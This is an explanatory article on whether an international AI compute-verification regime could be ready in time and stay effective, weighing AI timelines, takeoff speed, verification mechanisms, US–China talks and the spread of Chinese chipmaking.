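# How AI timelines and takeoff speed determine whether a compute verification window suffices

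## The compute verification window and the test for whether it lasts

Compute verification is a proposed way to check that the parties to an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) keep their promises. Inspectors would track the specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators, that developers need to train and run advanced AI systems. "Compute" means both this processing power and the hardware that supplies it.

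A government that slowed its own AI developers would want verification because it would worry that a rival was racing ahead in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is keeping to the rules, usually because it would expose a breach. They have the United States and China in mind, and they assume that any cheater would be a state with money and skill.

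Verification by tracking chips works only while few firms can make the chips and dangerous AI systems need a great many of them. The compute verification window is the period in which both conditions hold well enough. It will probably close eventually, because chipmaking may spread to more countries and better methods already let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Whether it stays open long enough depends on when dangerous AI arrives and on what happens in the years after that.

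### Why compute, when data and algorithms will not do

Developers need data, algorithms (the methods by which a system learns), compute and skilled people to build AI systems. In principle, an agreement could restrict any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, compares these inputs on four properties and includes the finished model for contrast.

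| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and nobody should read them as measurements, but the reasons behind them are fairly solid.

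Large computing clusters are detectable because of their size. Sastry and colleagues considered a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which are data-centre chips designed by the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's servers hold eight H100s and draw 10.2 kilowatts each, so the cluster needs 2,500 servers and more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Buildings of that kind cover the area of several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and need permits and a grid connection. A determined state could still put one underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the machines inside are computing.

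Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are also rivalrous, because while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can. Published data and algorithms are neither, because copying them costs almost nothing and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. As an example, Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

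Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and every chip has a rated speed, memory and bandwidth. Analysts can therefore compare different chip models in H100-equivalents, which express performance relative to a single H100. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

These properties make possible the kind of agreement that Barnett (2026) sketches in *The Closing Window*, following an earlier draft treaty. States would ban training runs above a set compute threshold. They would move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into data centres with monitoring that could distinguish training (the stage in which a model learns) from inference (running a finished model). They would also track new chips from the factory to those data centres, restrict research that would make the threshold obsolete, and let rivals check all of it.

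Scher and Thiergart, who like Barnett wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain why such a regime should track chips and not rely on spotting secret data centres. A covert data centre may escape notice, and better distributed training methods could let many small sites act as one large one. Inspectors would therefore first locate the chips, using declarations and visits or factory records, and then monitor them continuously with cameras or location reports from the chips themselves. Inspectors would not have to search later for chips that were registered at the factory.

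### Where the supply chain narrows

That starting point is feasible because the supply chain for advanced AI chips runs through a few companies. The first bottleneck is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues note a dissenting view that other equipment could also make high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently.

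TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, had about 90 per cent of the contract market for leading-edge chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at roughly 90 per cent.

The third chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Barnett lists it, along with EUV machines, among the inputs that only a handful of suppliers provide. The fourth is advanced packaging, which in cutting-edge AI chips mounts the processor and its memory stacks together as one unit. A packaging plant is therefore a natural place to count finished accelerators, whoever made the parts.

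Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips that dealers have already resold, some through smugglers and some perhaps into military sites that no government wants to open to inspectors. Narrow supply therefore does little about existing chips, but it caps the rate at which the unknown part of the stock can grow.

Concentration also gives governments leverage, because a few allied countries can refuse chips from their few suppliers to a state that will not accept inspection. Discussions often conflate this leverage with the ability to count chips, but one could be lost before the other. If China made its own advanced chips and belonged to the agreement, inspectors could count chips at Chinese factories as they would at Taiwanese ones, though they would have more sites to visit and more reason to suspect a hidden one. The leverage would be lost much earlier than the ability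 to count. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) refers to this loss of leverage when it warns that domestic chip production could remove the present opportunity for control through a centralised supply chain.

### The simple argument about the closing window

Timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody can date something so broad, so forecasters use narrower stand-ins. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people across most mental work. Another is fully automated AI research and development, the point at which AI systems can improve AI without human researchers. A forecast for one is not a forecast for the other, so it matters which one an author has dated.

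Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or less, while a slow one takes years and governments can watch it happen.

In its simplest form, the closing-window argument is that compute verification needs concentrated chipmaking, and chipmaking is concentrated now but will spread. If transformative AI arrives before chipmaking spreads, the concentration will have lasted long enough, so the argument concludes that short timelines are good for verification.

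*AGI Timelines in Governance*, a forum post by Siméon Campos (simeon_c, 2022), uses 2030 as a dividing line. If AGI arrived before then, Campos gave a 60 per cent chance that compute would still be centralised when it did. If it arrived later, he gave a 90 per cent chance that there would be more suppliers, counting only those with over 1 per cent of their market. He concluded that there is room for compute governance if AGI arrives before 2030, and that strategies relying on the compute companies look worse if it arrives later. The figures are personal estimates, which he said were likely to change.

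Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, gives a similar but more detailed picture. If fully automated AI research comes by the end of 2027, transformative AI will very likely emerge from one of today's leading American companies, with the United States controlling the hardware supply chains. If it comes by 2035, there is a substantial possibility that China leads, especially if it builds its own chip supply chain. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

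The simple argument seems right about direction. Each year of delay gives other countries another year to learn chipmaking, and American export controls strengthen their motive to do so. But concentrated chipmaking only makes verification possible. Somebody still has to negotiate the agreement, train the inspectors, find the existing chips and develop monitoring that a rival state cannot fool. In his table, Campos put 70 per cent on national policy having no strong positive effect if AGI arrives before 2030, and he warned that coordination among many actors is slow. Forethought's 2027 scenario likewise assumes that no binding international agreement about transformative AI exists when the technology arrives. Chipmaking is thus most concentrated in the futures where a verification regime that could use this concentration is least likely to exist.

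Barnett gives the main reason to doubt that the regime could come late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes a single cluster of a few. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, come to around one terabyte for the top openly released models. A developer can easily copy them, and ordinary training already leaves many copies on many chips. No known method lets one state prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors therefore have to monitor inference as well as training, even on small clusters they could previously ignore. A late regime could still hold back the model's successors, but it would have missed the original large training run, which is what chip tracking is best at catching.

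The simple argument also leaves out the period after transformative AI arrives, which is when an agreement to restrain AI would start to be useful. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* describes the purpose of a verified global moratorium as gaining time for technical alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend), governance or defensive measures. Chip tracking has to keep working until one of these makes the danger manageable without it. If it fails before then, each party will have to guess what the others are doing, with dangerous AI already within reach.

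### The test with four dates

Putting these points together takes four dates.

The readiness date, R, is when a verification regime is built, agreed and working. Neither a signed treaty without inspectors nor a verification chip that no state has agreed to use meets this definition.

The arrival date, A, is when the first developer can build AI dangerous enough to need verified limits. It is set by that ability rather than by the moment of any harm, for the reason just given about deletion. The date also depends on how one defines "dangerous enough". Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a harmful one, or if someone could modify it into one, which puts arrival earlier than a definition based on direct harm would.

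The end date, E, is when means other than compute verification have brought the danger under control. The danger period runs from arrival, A, to E, so its length is D = E − A.

The closing date, C, is when tracking chips no longer gives adequate assurance, because chipmaking has spread or because dangerous systems need too few chips to track.

Verification has to be working throughout the danger period. The stretch from A to E must therefore lie inside the stretch from R to C, which gives two conditions:

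R ≤ A and C ≥ E.

The four-date test is this reference's own combination of arguments from the works named above, whose authors have not endorsed it as a whole. It tests only timing, so a regime that passes may still fail because its cameras are poor or because nobody punishes a breach.

Compared with this test, the simple argument amounts to A ≤ C. It omits the readiness condition, R ≤ A, and weakens the closing condition by using the time when danger arrives instead of the time when it ends.

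A little rearrangement shows what this costs. Since E = A + D, the closing condition is the same as A ≤ C − D, and the two conditions together become

R ≤ A ≤ C − D.

The test therefore sets both an earliest and a latest acceptable arrival date. Earlier arrival makes the closing condition easier to meet but the readiness condition harder, so short timelines help only until A reaches R. Acceptable dates exist only if C − R ≥ D, meaning that the regime can be in working order for at least as long as the danger lasts. Governments can widen the range by a year for each year they bring R forward or push C back.

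Timelines determine A, and E shifts with it. Takeoff speed mainly affects D, and therefore E. If AI systems go from human-level research to far beyond it in a few months, the outcome may be decided quickly, for better or worse. If that takes many years, several developers may spend those years at or near the dangerous level while chipmaking spreads. Forethought points out that a slow takeoff also gives institutions more warning and more help from AI systems that people can still control. That might shorten the dangerous period.

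### An example with round numbers

Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that a regime could be working in 2030, that chip tracking stops giving adequate assurance in 2038, and that the danger period lasts four years. For the regime to cover the whole danger period, arrival must fall between 2030 and 2034, because a later arrival would leave less than four years before 2038.

| Arrival | End | Ready by arrival? | Open until the end? | Simple argument |
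|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2032 | No, two years late | Yes | Passes |
| 2031 | 2035 | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 2034 | 2038 | Yes | Yes, with nothing to spare | Passes |
| 2037 | 2041 | Yes | No, three years short | Passes |

In the 2028 row, inspectors start work two years too late. Under the simple argument, the window still suffices in that row, as it does in every other, and by the widest margin, because dangerous AI arrives ten years before the window closes.

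If the four arrival dates are equally likely, the chance of passing the full test is one in two, although the median arrival date, halfway between 2031 and 2034, passes comfortably. Working with a single date is therefore misleading. A commenter on Campos's post, alexrjl, complained that people quote a median as shorthand for a whole distribution and then argue as if only the median were possible. Moving the median by two years, alexrjl added, may change the probability that AGI arrives by a given year by only a few percentage points. All four dates are probability distributions, so the quantity that matters is the probability that both conditions hold together.

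That probability also can't be worked out from four separate forecasts, because the dates move together. Forethought gives two reasons to expect slower takeoffs on longer timelines. First, of the feedback loops that could speed up AI (better software, better chip designs and more chip factories), the fast ones probably get automated early. Second, if each improvement in AI is simply harder to achieve, AI both arrives later and improves more slowly afterward. If this is right, and a slower takeoff does mean a longer danger period, then late arrival makes the closing condition harder to meet in two ways, because the danger period both starts later and lasts longer. If the danger period in the 2034 row lasts six years instead of four, it ends in 2040, the row fails, and the chance of passing drops from one in two to one in four.

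Other links between the dates work in the opposite direction. Barnett thinks that leaders who would refuse intrusive inspections today may accept them once they believe the alternative is a race to catastrophe. If so, signs that A is near would bring R forward, although political will cannot speed up all of the engineering. The closing date also depends on export controls, which keep chips from untracked owners for now but, as Sastry and colleagues warn, give China more reason to build a supply chain free of American involvement.

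### Closing is gradual

The closing date, C, is the most likely of the four dates to mislead, because chip tracking doesn't stop working on a particular day. Whether it works depends on how many chips a cheat could hide from inspectors compared with how many a dangerous training run needs. Smuggling and the spread of chipmaking raise the first number, while gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning the capability that a given amount of compute yields, lower the second. As the gap narrows, inspectors can partly compensate by watching smaller clusters at greater expense, but at some point the parties no longer find the results convincing. C is that point, and a nervous government will place it earlier than a relaxed one.

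The point also depends on what an agreement is for. Sastry and colleagues grant that training a model of a given ability in secret gets a little easier each year, but they argue that the most capable models at any time will still come from the few actors with the most compute, provided that scaling continues to improve models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes from this that governing the frontier as it moves will probably be enough, with no need to control any fixed level of ability forever. This is a good answer for an agreement that lets development continue under common safety rules.

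It is much weaker for an agreement that stops development. Parties that comply with such an agreement stop advancing, so a cheater needs only to reach a fixed dangerous level of capability, which takes less compute each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can stay under a training threshold by reusing or fine-tuning an existing model, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. With the same chip supply, the verification window could therefore close years later for an agreement on safety rules than for a ban.

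Some of the erosion would also be hard to undo. Barnett classes the scattering of chips as difficult to reverse and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He also finds no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell before training how capable a model will be. He recommends that governments act early rather than wait for a signal that may come too late. In terms of the four dates, that means planning for a closing date well before the median estimate, since guessing too early means paying for some unneeded inspections, while guessing too late may leave a government with no regime when it needs one.

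## How soon verification could be working

The readiness date, R, is the first day when engineers have developed ways to monitor AI chips, those methods are in place across enough of the world's chips, and rival governments have agreed to the monitoring.

Researchers' estimates of how long verification would take to start working range from almost no time to eight years, mostly because the researchers have different methods in mind. A regime that relies on special circuits inside the chips can't start until chip companies have designed those circuits and sold enough chips that contain them. Inspectors with cameras need little new technology, so they would be waiting almost entirely for an agreement.

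### Monitoring built into the chips

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Samar Ansari of the University of Chester reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware, verifying claims about its use or enforcing limits on it. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale adapted from the readiness levels that engineers use for new technology. Some received two ratings because a simple version exists but a tougher one does not.

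| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Site inspections, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | A chip registry, software that estimates where a chip is |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, with no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, hardware off-switches |
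| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to a product | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically |

Ansari alone made these ratings from the published literature, without a panel of experts, and took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. Ansari concedes that chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along in private.

Ansari then considered which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty and self-regulation by industry. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most were the least mature. A domestic regulator can use the records that cloud companies already keep, and can punish a company that falsifies them. A treaty partner can't rely on records kept by the state it suspects, so it wants evidence that the owner of the chips cannot forge.

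A meter on the chip would be one source of such evidence. It would count the chip's operations so that inspectors could add up the compute used in a training run. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Another design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip that each stop working when their licence runs out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a per cent. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add defences against tampering, but space on the chip is probably not the main obstacle.

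The main obstacle is that a state that cheats has physical possession of the chips, and its laboratories can open a processor and edit its circuits. Ansari doubts that any state could do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor that someone inserts at the factory and that spreads through a whole production run. Ansari's standard for a treaty is therefore hardware on which inspectors can later find evidence of tampering, rather than unbreakable hardware.

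Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reacts to intrusion. The processor monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip and keeps records that inspectors can trust. Its designers, whom Ansari quotes, are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

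In proof of training, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights during training, and inspectors re-run sampled stretches to check whether the declared data and code lead from one snapshot to the next. The inspectors would need a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, which nobody has built.

Ansari takes the time estimate for on-chip mechanisms from Onni Aarne and colleagues (2024). They expected leading chip firms to need 18 months to 4 years for development, and a further 4 years before the new chips were widespread enough. The two stages add up to 5.5 to 8 years (Ansari rounds this to "6 to 8+ years"), which puts on-chip verification between mid-2032 and late 2034, counting from December 2026.

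The deployment stage takes so long because old chips keep working. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and nobody retired any chips, older chips would still provide one-sixteenth of it four years after the first new chips shipped. Inspectors would have to monitor those older chips by some other means, and whether they could tolerate that remainder depends on how much compute a dangerous training run needs.

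Ansari compares these dates with the period when a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking, which gives governments the leverage to insist on new circuits. In the pessimistic scenario this leverage has eroded by about 2032, and in the optimistic one it lasts until about 2036. Both scenarios are rough, but they leave little time. If an on-chip regime is ready at the earliest date and the leverage lasts until 2036, the regime would have about four years to work. If it is ready at the latest date and the leverage is gone by 2032, it would come about two years too late. Under the four-date test, on-chip verification could therefore cover a danger period of four years at most, and in the bad case it could cover none.

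### What inspectors could do without new chips

Scher and Thiergart think the simplest way to locate chips, through declarations, site visits and cameras, could begin immediately, given access. Ansari agrees that inspection can be deployed now, but says its main limit is labour, because inspectors can't be everywhere all the time. Ansari also considers inspection a core part of what a treaty would need, so it is an important exception to the finding about immature mechanisms.

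Counting chips doesn't reveal what they compute. Monitoring electricity use helps a little, because a large training run draws high, steady power for weeks, and facilities already meter their power. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. The 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would draw more than 160 times as much. But a meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work.

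A rule that certain machines must be off avoids most of this difficulty, because an inspector who finds a data centre without power has no computation to classify. Satellite images and electricity data can confirm that a chip factory has stopped, according to research that Ansari cites. A shutdown is therefore one of the quickest things to verify, but one of the hardest to agree to, because the owners also lose every legitimate use of the machines.

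Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise in which the data centre keeps running but inspectors restrict its wiring. They would allow fast connections within groups of, for instance, 128 chips, and only very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model produces but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but would not need to see any code. Ansari is less hopeful about such restrictions, because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips.

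*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six layers of verification, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews. One layer uses security features in the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, either taps on the network between chips or sensors that record quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These three could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until substantial research and building work is complete.

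Nobody knows how well verification layers that rely on people work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal they are. Large projects need many staff, which helps. But Baker and colleagues think these layers are unlikely to be robust for small-scale use of a powerful model, since that takes only a few people. A verifier would have to worry about such use once a dangerous model existed.

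Baker and colleagues also split verification into four parts: checking that declared models and their outputs match the developer's claims, checking that they have the required properties, accounting for all the computing at known sites, and checking that no hidden sites exist. A sensible cheat would target the weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the cheat would hide a data centre and face a 20 per cent risk of being caught. Inspections at declared sites could therefore be working well long before the regime as a whole is ready.

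### Why the estimates differ

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) gives an estimate that falls between the timelines for immediate inspections and new chips. It assesses whether states could verify several types of agreement if they tried today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. For rules on what data centres compute, the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The five years are an assumption of the comparison, not a forecast of the exact time needed. Elsewhere, the report gives the time as "within a few years".

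Their deliberately pessimistic assumptions are that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that the treaty must also cover. Their estimate is still sooner than the on-chip estimate because their scheme doesn't need a new generation of AI chips. Technicians would install dedicated verification hardware in existing data centres, and all sides would need one data centre that they have checked and can use to run confidential tests.

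Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips, which would avoid most of the wait for old hardware to go out of use. They expected the vast majority of the other methods they surveyed to need years of research before they could be used.

| Method | Preparation time | If work starts in December 2026 | Source |
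|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts, cameras | None, given access | As soon as states agree | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Relatively little | Soon after states agree, or before | Baker and colleagues |
| One FlexHEG design, added to existing chips | Under 2 years, plus fitting | Before the end of 2028, plus fitting | Scher and Thiergart |
| Verification hardware and a shared data centre | Up to 5 years of serious effort | By the end of 2031 | Harack and colleagues |
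| Mechanisms inside new chips | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to late 2034 | Aarne and colleagues, through Ansari |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because each describes a different kind of regime. They are also less independent than they seem, since Aarne and Scher both co-wrote Harack's report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's. The field is small, and its researchers may share the same mistakes.

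All the technical dates assume that somebody starts now and pays for the work. Scher and Thiergart published their estimate of under two years in November 2024. Seventeen months later, Ansari reported that nobody had yet fabricated a FlexHEG or tested one against physical attack. The estimate may still have been right about how long the engineering takes, but it did not predict when anyone would do it.

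*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a mid-2026 post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot in which the firm taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes parts of the declared work. The post also reports that a startup, Lucid Computing, is running tests on racks of H100 servers with a government-funded team that tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the failures too. Amodo has an interest in presenting its field as promising, and its pilot uses a single rack, which holds a minute fraction of the chips in a large cluster. Still, the field has most lacked deliberate attacks on working equipment, and results from such attacks would help estimate R more than another survey of proposals would.

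### The political starting point in late 2026

Apart from intelligence work and satellite images, these methods let one government monitor another only if the other agrees to it. The United States and China only recently began formal talks on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the talks came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and at first only the Chinese government announced them.

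Both governments confirmed the dialogue in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term. Under both texts, the two countries will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold their next exchange in or by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

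An incident channel is useful, but it doesn't verify anything, because each side chooses what to report and the other has no agreed way to check it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there had been no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Before the November trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out wider aims for the dialogue, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. Joint work on testing could later help inspectors decide what to look for, but sharing a testing method is much easier than proving which model somebody tested.

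Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

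This is about the least verifiable subject the two leaders could have chosen. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today, and still only to a limited extent after five years of serious effort. They rate data-centre computing as not verifiable today but verifiable after the same five years of effort. A promise about military decisions gives neither government a reason to count chips, train inspectors or open data centres, so it does little to bring R forward, though it may well be worth having and may make later talks easier.

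Trade policy was meanwhile moving the other way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions give the United States something to offer in a negotiation, but they also give Chinese officials more reason to suspect any monitoring device from an American supplier. That suspicion is a particular problem for on-chip mechanisms, because both sides would have to trust the design. If joint vetting has to come before development, the years of engineering would start only after the years of negotiation, when the two might otherwise have overlapped.

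Trump's position is unclear. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". His administration has settled for a domestic accord with American companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire external auditors for model safety by the end of December 2026 and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. American auditors could gain experience that an international inspectorate would later need, but the accord gives China no access to their findings.

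Researchers' proposals go much further. A report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training, with verification at its centre. In late November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues brought together Chinese and Western researchers to discuss how the two countries could turn broad commitments into claims that each can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for jointly trusted research on the mechanisms and more contact with public authorities. Governments would normally settle such matters well before inspectors could start work, which suggests that verification is still at an early stage.

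### Whether compute governance is too slow for short timelines

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years sometimes dismiss compute governance altogether, arguing that it takes too long. That is a fair objection to mechanisms built into new chips, which would not be in widespread use until mid-2032 even if work started immediately.

The usual argument is that monitoring large training runs needs no on-chip mechanisms, because inspectors can find big clusters, count the chips, watch the power supply and limit the connections between machines. This seems right to me as far as the technology goes. Scher and Thiergart likewise think verification is feasible for many agreements, even if governments need it very soon.

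But the reply covers the training of new models much better than the use of finished ones. It also assumes that inspectors get access to almost everything, to make up for the missing technology. A military or a company would find foreign inspectors in its data centre much harder to accept than a FlexHEG, which might show that the data centre kept the rules without revealing its secrets.

Short timelines therefore make the difficulty political rather than technical. For the low-technology route, R is roughly the date of the agreement plus the time it takes to declare, find and register the chips. As an illustration, if the two governments signed an agreement at the end of 2028 and those steps took a year, R would fall at the end of 2029, at least two and a half years before any on-chip system would be ready. If they signed in 2035, the inspectors' ability to start quickly would not help.

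No one has a good estimate of the signing date. Ansari points out that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has gaps. But Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to deep and relatively quick cooperation, in the first case between bitter rivals. A serious AI accident might do the same. But a regime that waits for an accident risks starting after the arrival date, and states can't improvise every part of it in a crisis. They could prepare the slow parts without a treaty by agreeing on standards for chip registries, training inspectors and paying for pilots, leaving less to do after signing.

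The wait also depends on what the agreement requires. Inspectors can check a halt on large training runs with fairly crude tools, especially if the machines are off. If development continues under safety rules, they would have to establish which model a company trained, on what data, and whether it passed its tests. Most of the immature technology is for these checks. Inspectors could be ready to verify a halt years before they could verify compliance with safety rules, which would partly make up for the fact that the window for a halt closes earlier.

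## How soon advanced chipmaking could spread

The window could close, at date C, because more countries learn to make advanced AI chips. Forecasts of when China will do so without foreign machines run from about 2028 to 2044. Much of that range exists because forecasters are dating different events, from a laboratory machine that makes a few working chips to factories that make millions. Inspectors would instead care about whether they could still account for nearly every AI chip made.

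### Measuring the spread

Three useful measures of how far chipmaking has spread are the share of the world's AI compute output that comes from outside today's main supply chain, the number of countries that can make advanced chips, and how much the newcomers still depend on imported machines and memory.

The number of countries with advanced chipmaking is the least informative measure of its spread. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits. TSMC in Taiwan began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. The other firms at the frontier are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, is at 7 nm. That makes three countries at the frontier and four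 at 7 nm or better. If an American ally joined them by buying machines from ASML, the count would rise, but inspectors would only have one more known factory to visit.

China is different because it is also trying to replace the machines and the memory, so it is the main case for the other two measures.

### What China makes now

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, and its best, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

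That ratio compares two companies, so it is not a share of world output. Epoch AI attributes about 80 per cent of China's AI compute production to Huawei, which would put China's total at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This is less than 5 per cent of China's and Nvidia's combined total. China's share of world output must be lower still, because the combined total leaves out Google, AMD and other designers.

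Some of the Chinese output also depends on foreign parts, the scarcest of which is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use HBM from Chinese plants. The other 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese firms can supply in volume, but it limits those chips mainly to one stage of running a finished model. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

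Projections beyond 2028 are less certain. In a deliberately optimistic calculation, Epoch AI assumes that China processes 18 times as much silicon for HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia might make in 2028, so Huawei would still be far behind, but it is also between half and three-quarters of what Nvidia will make in 2026. How much this shortfall matters depends on whether the danger comes from the most capable models at any given time or from a fixed level of ability, as with the two kinds of agreement compared earlier.

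In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in late 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion about the race. McGuire calculated that even on very aggressive assumptions, Huawei would make 5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. One assumption was that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate and four times the US Commerce Department's figure for China. Epoch AI now thinks that Huawei did make about 800,000. McGuire's conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output is so much larger than the error. But a verification regime could not tolerate a fourfold error in the number of chips, and these estimates differed that much even though Huawei publishes its product plans.

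Estimates of factory capacity are no more reliable. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), SMIC aims for a fivefold increase over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and for half a million by 2030. That implies a starting point of 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025. Huawei is also adding two factories, whose ownership is unclear.

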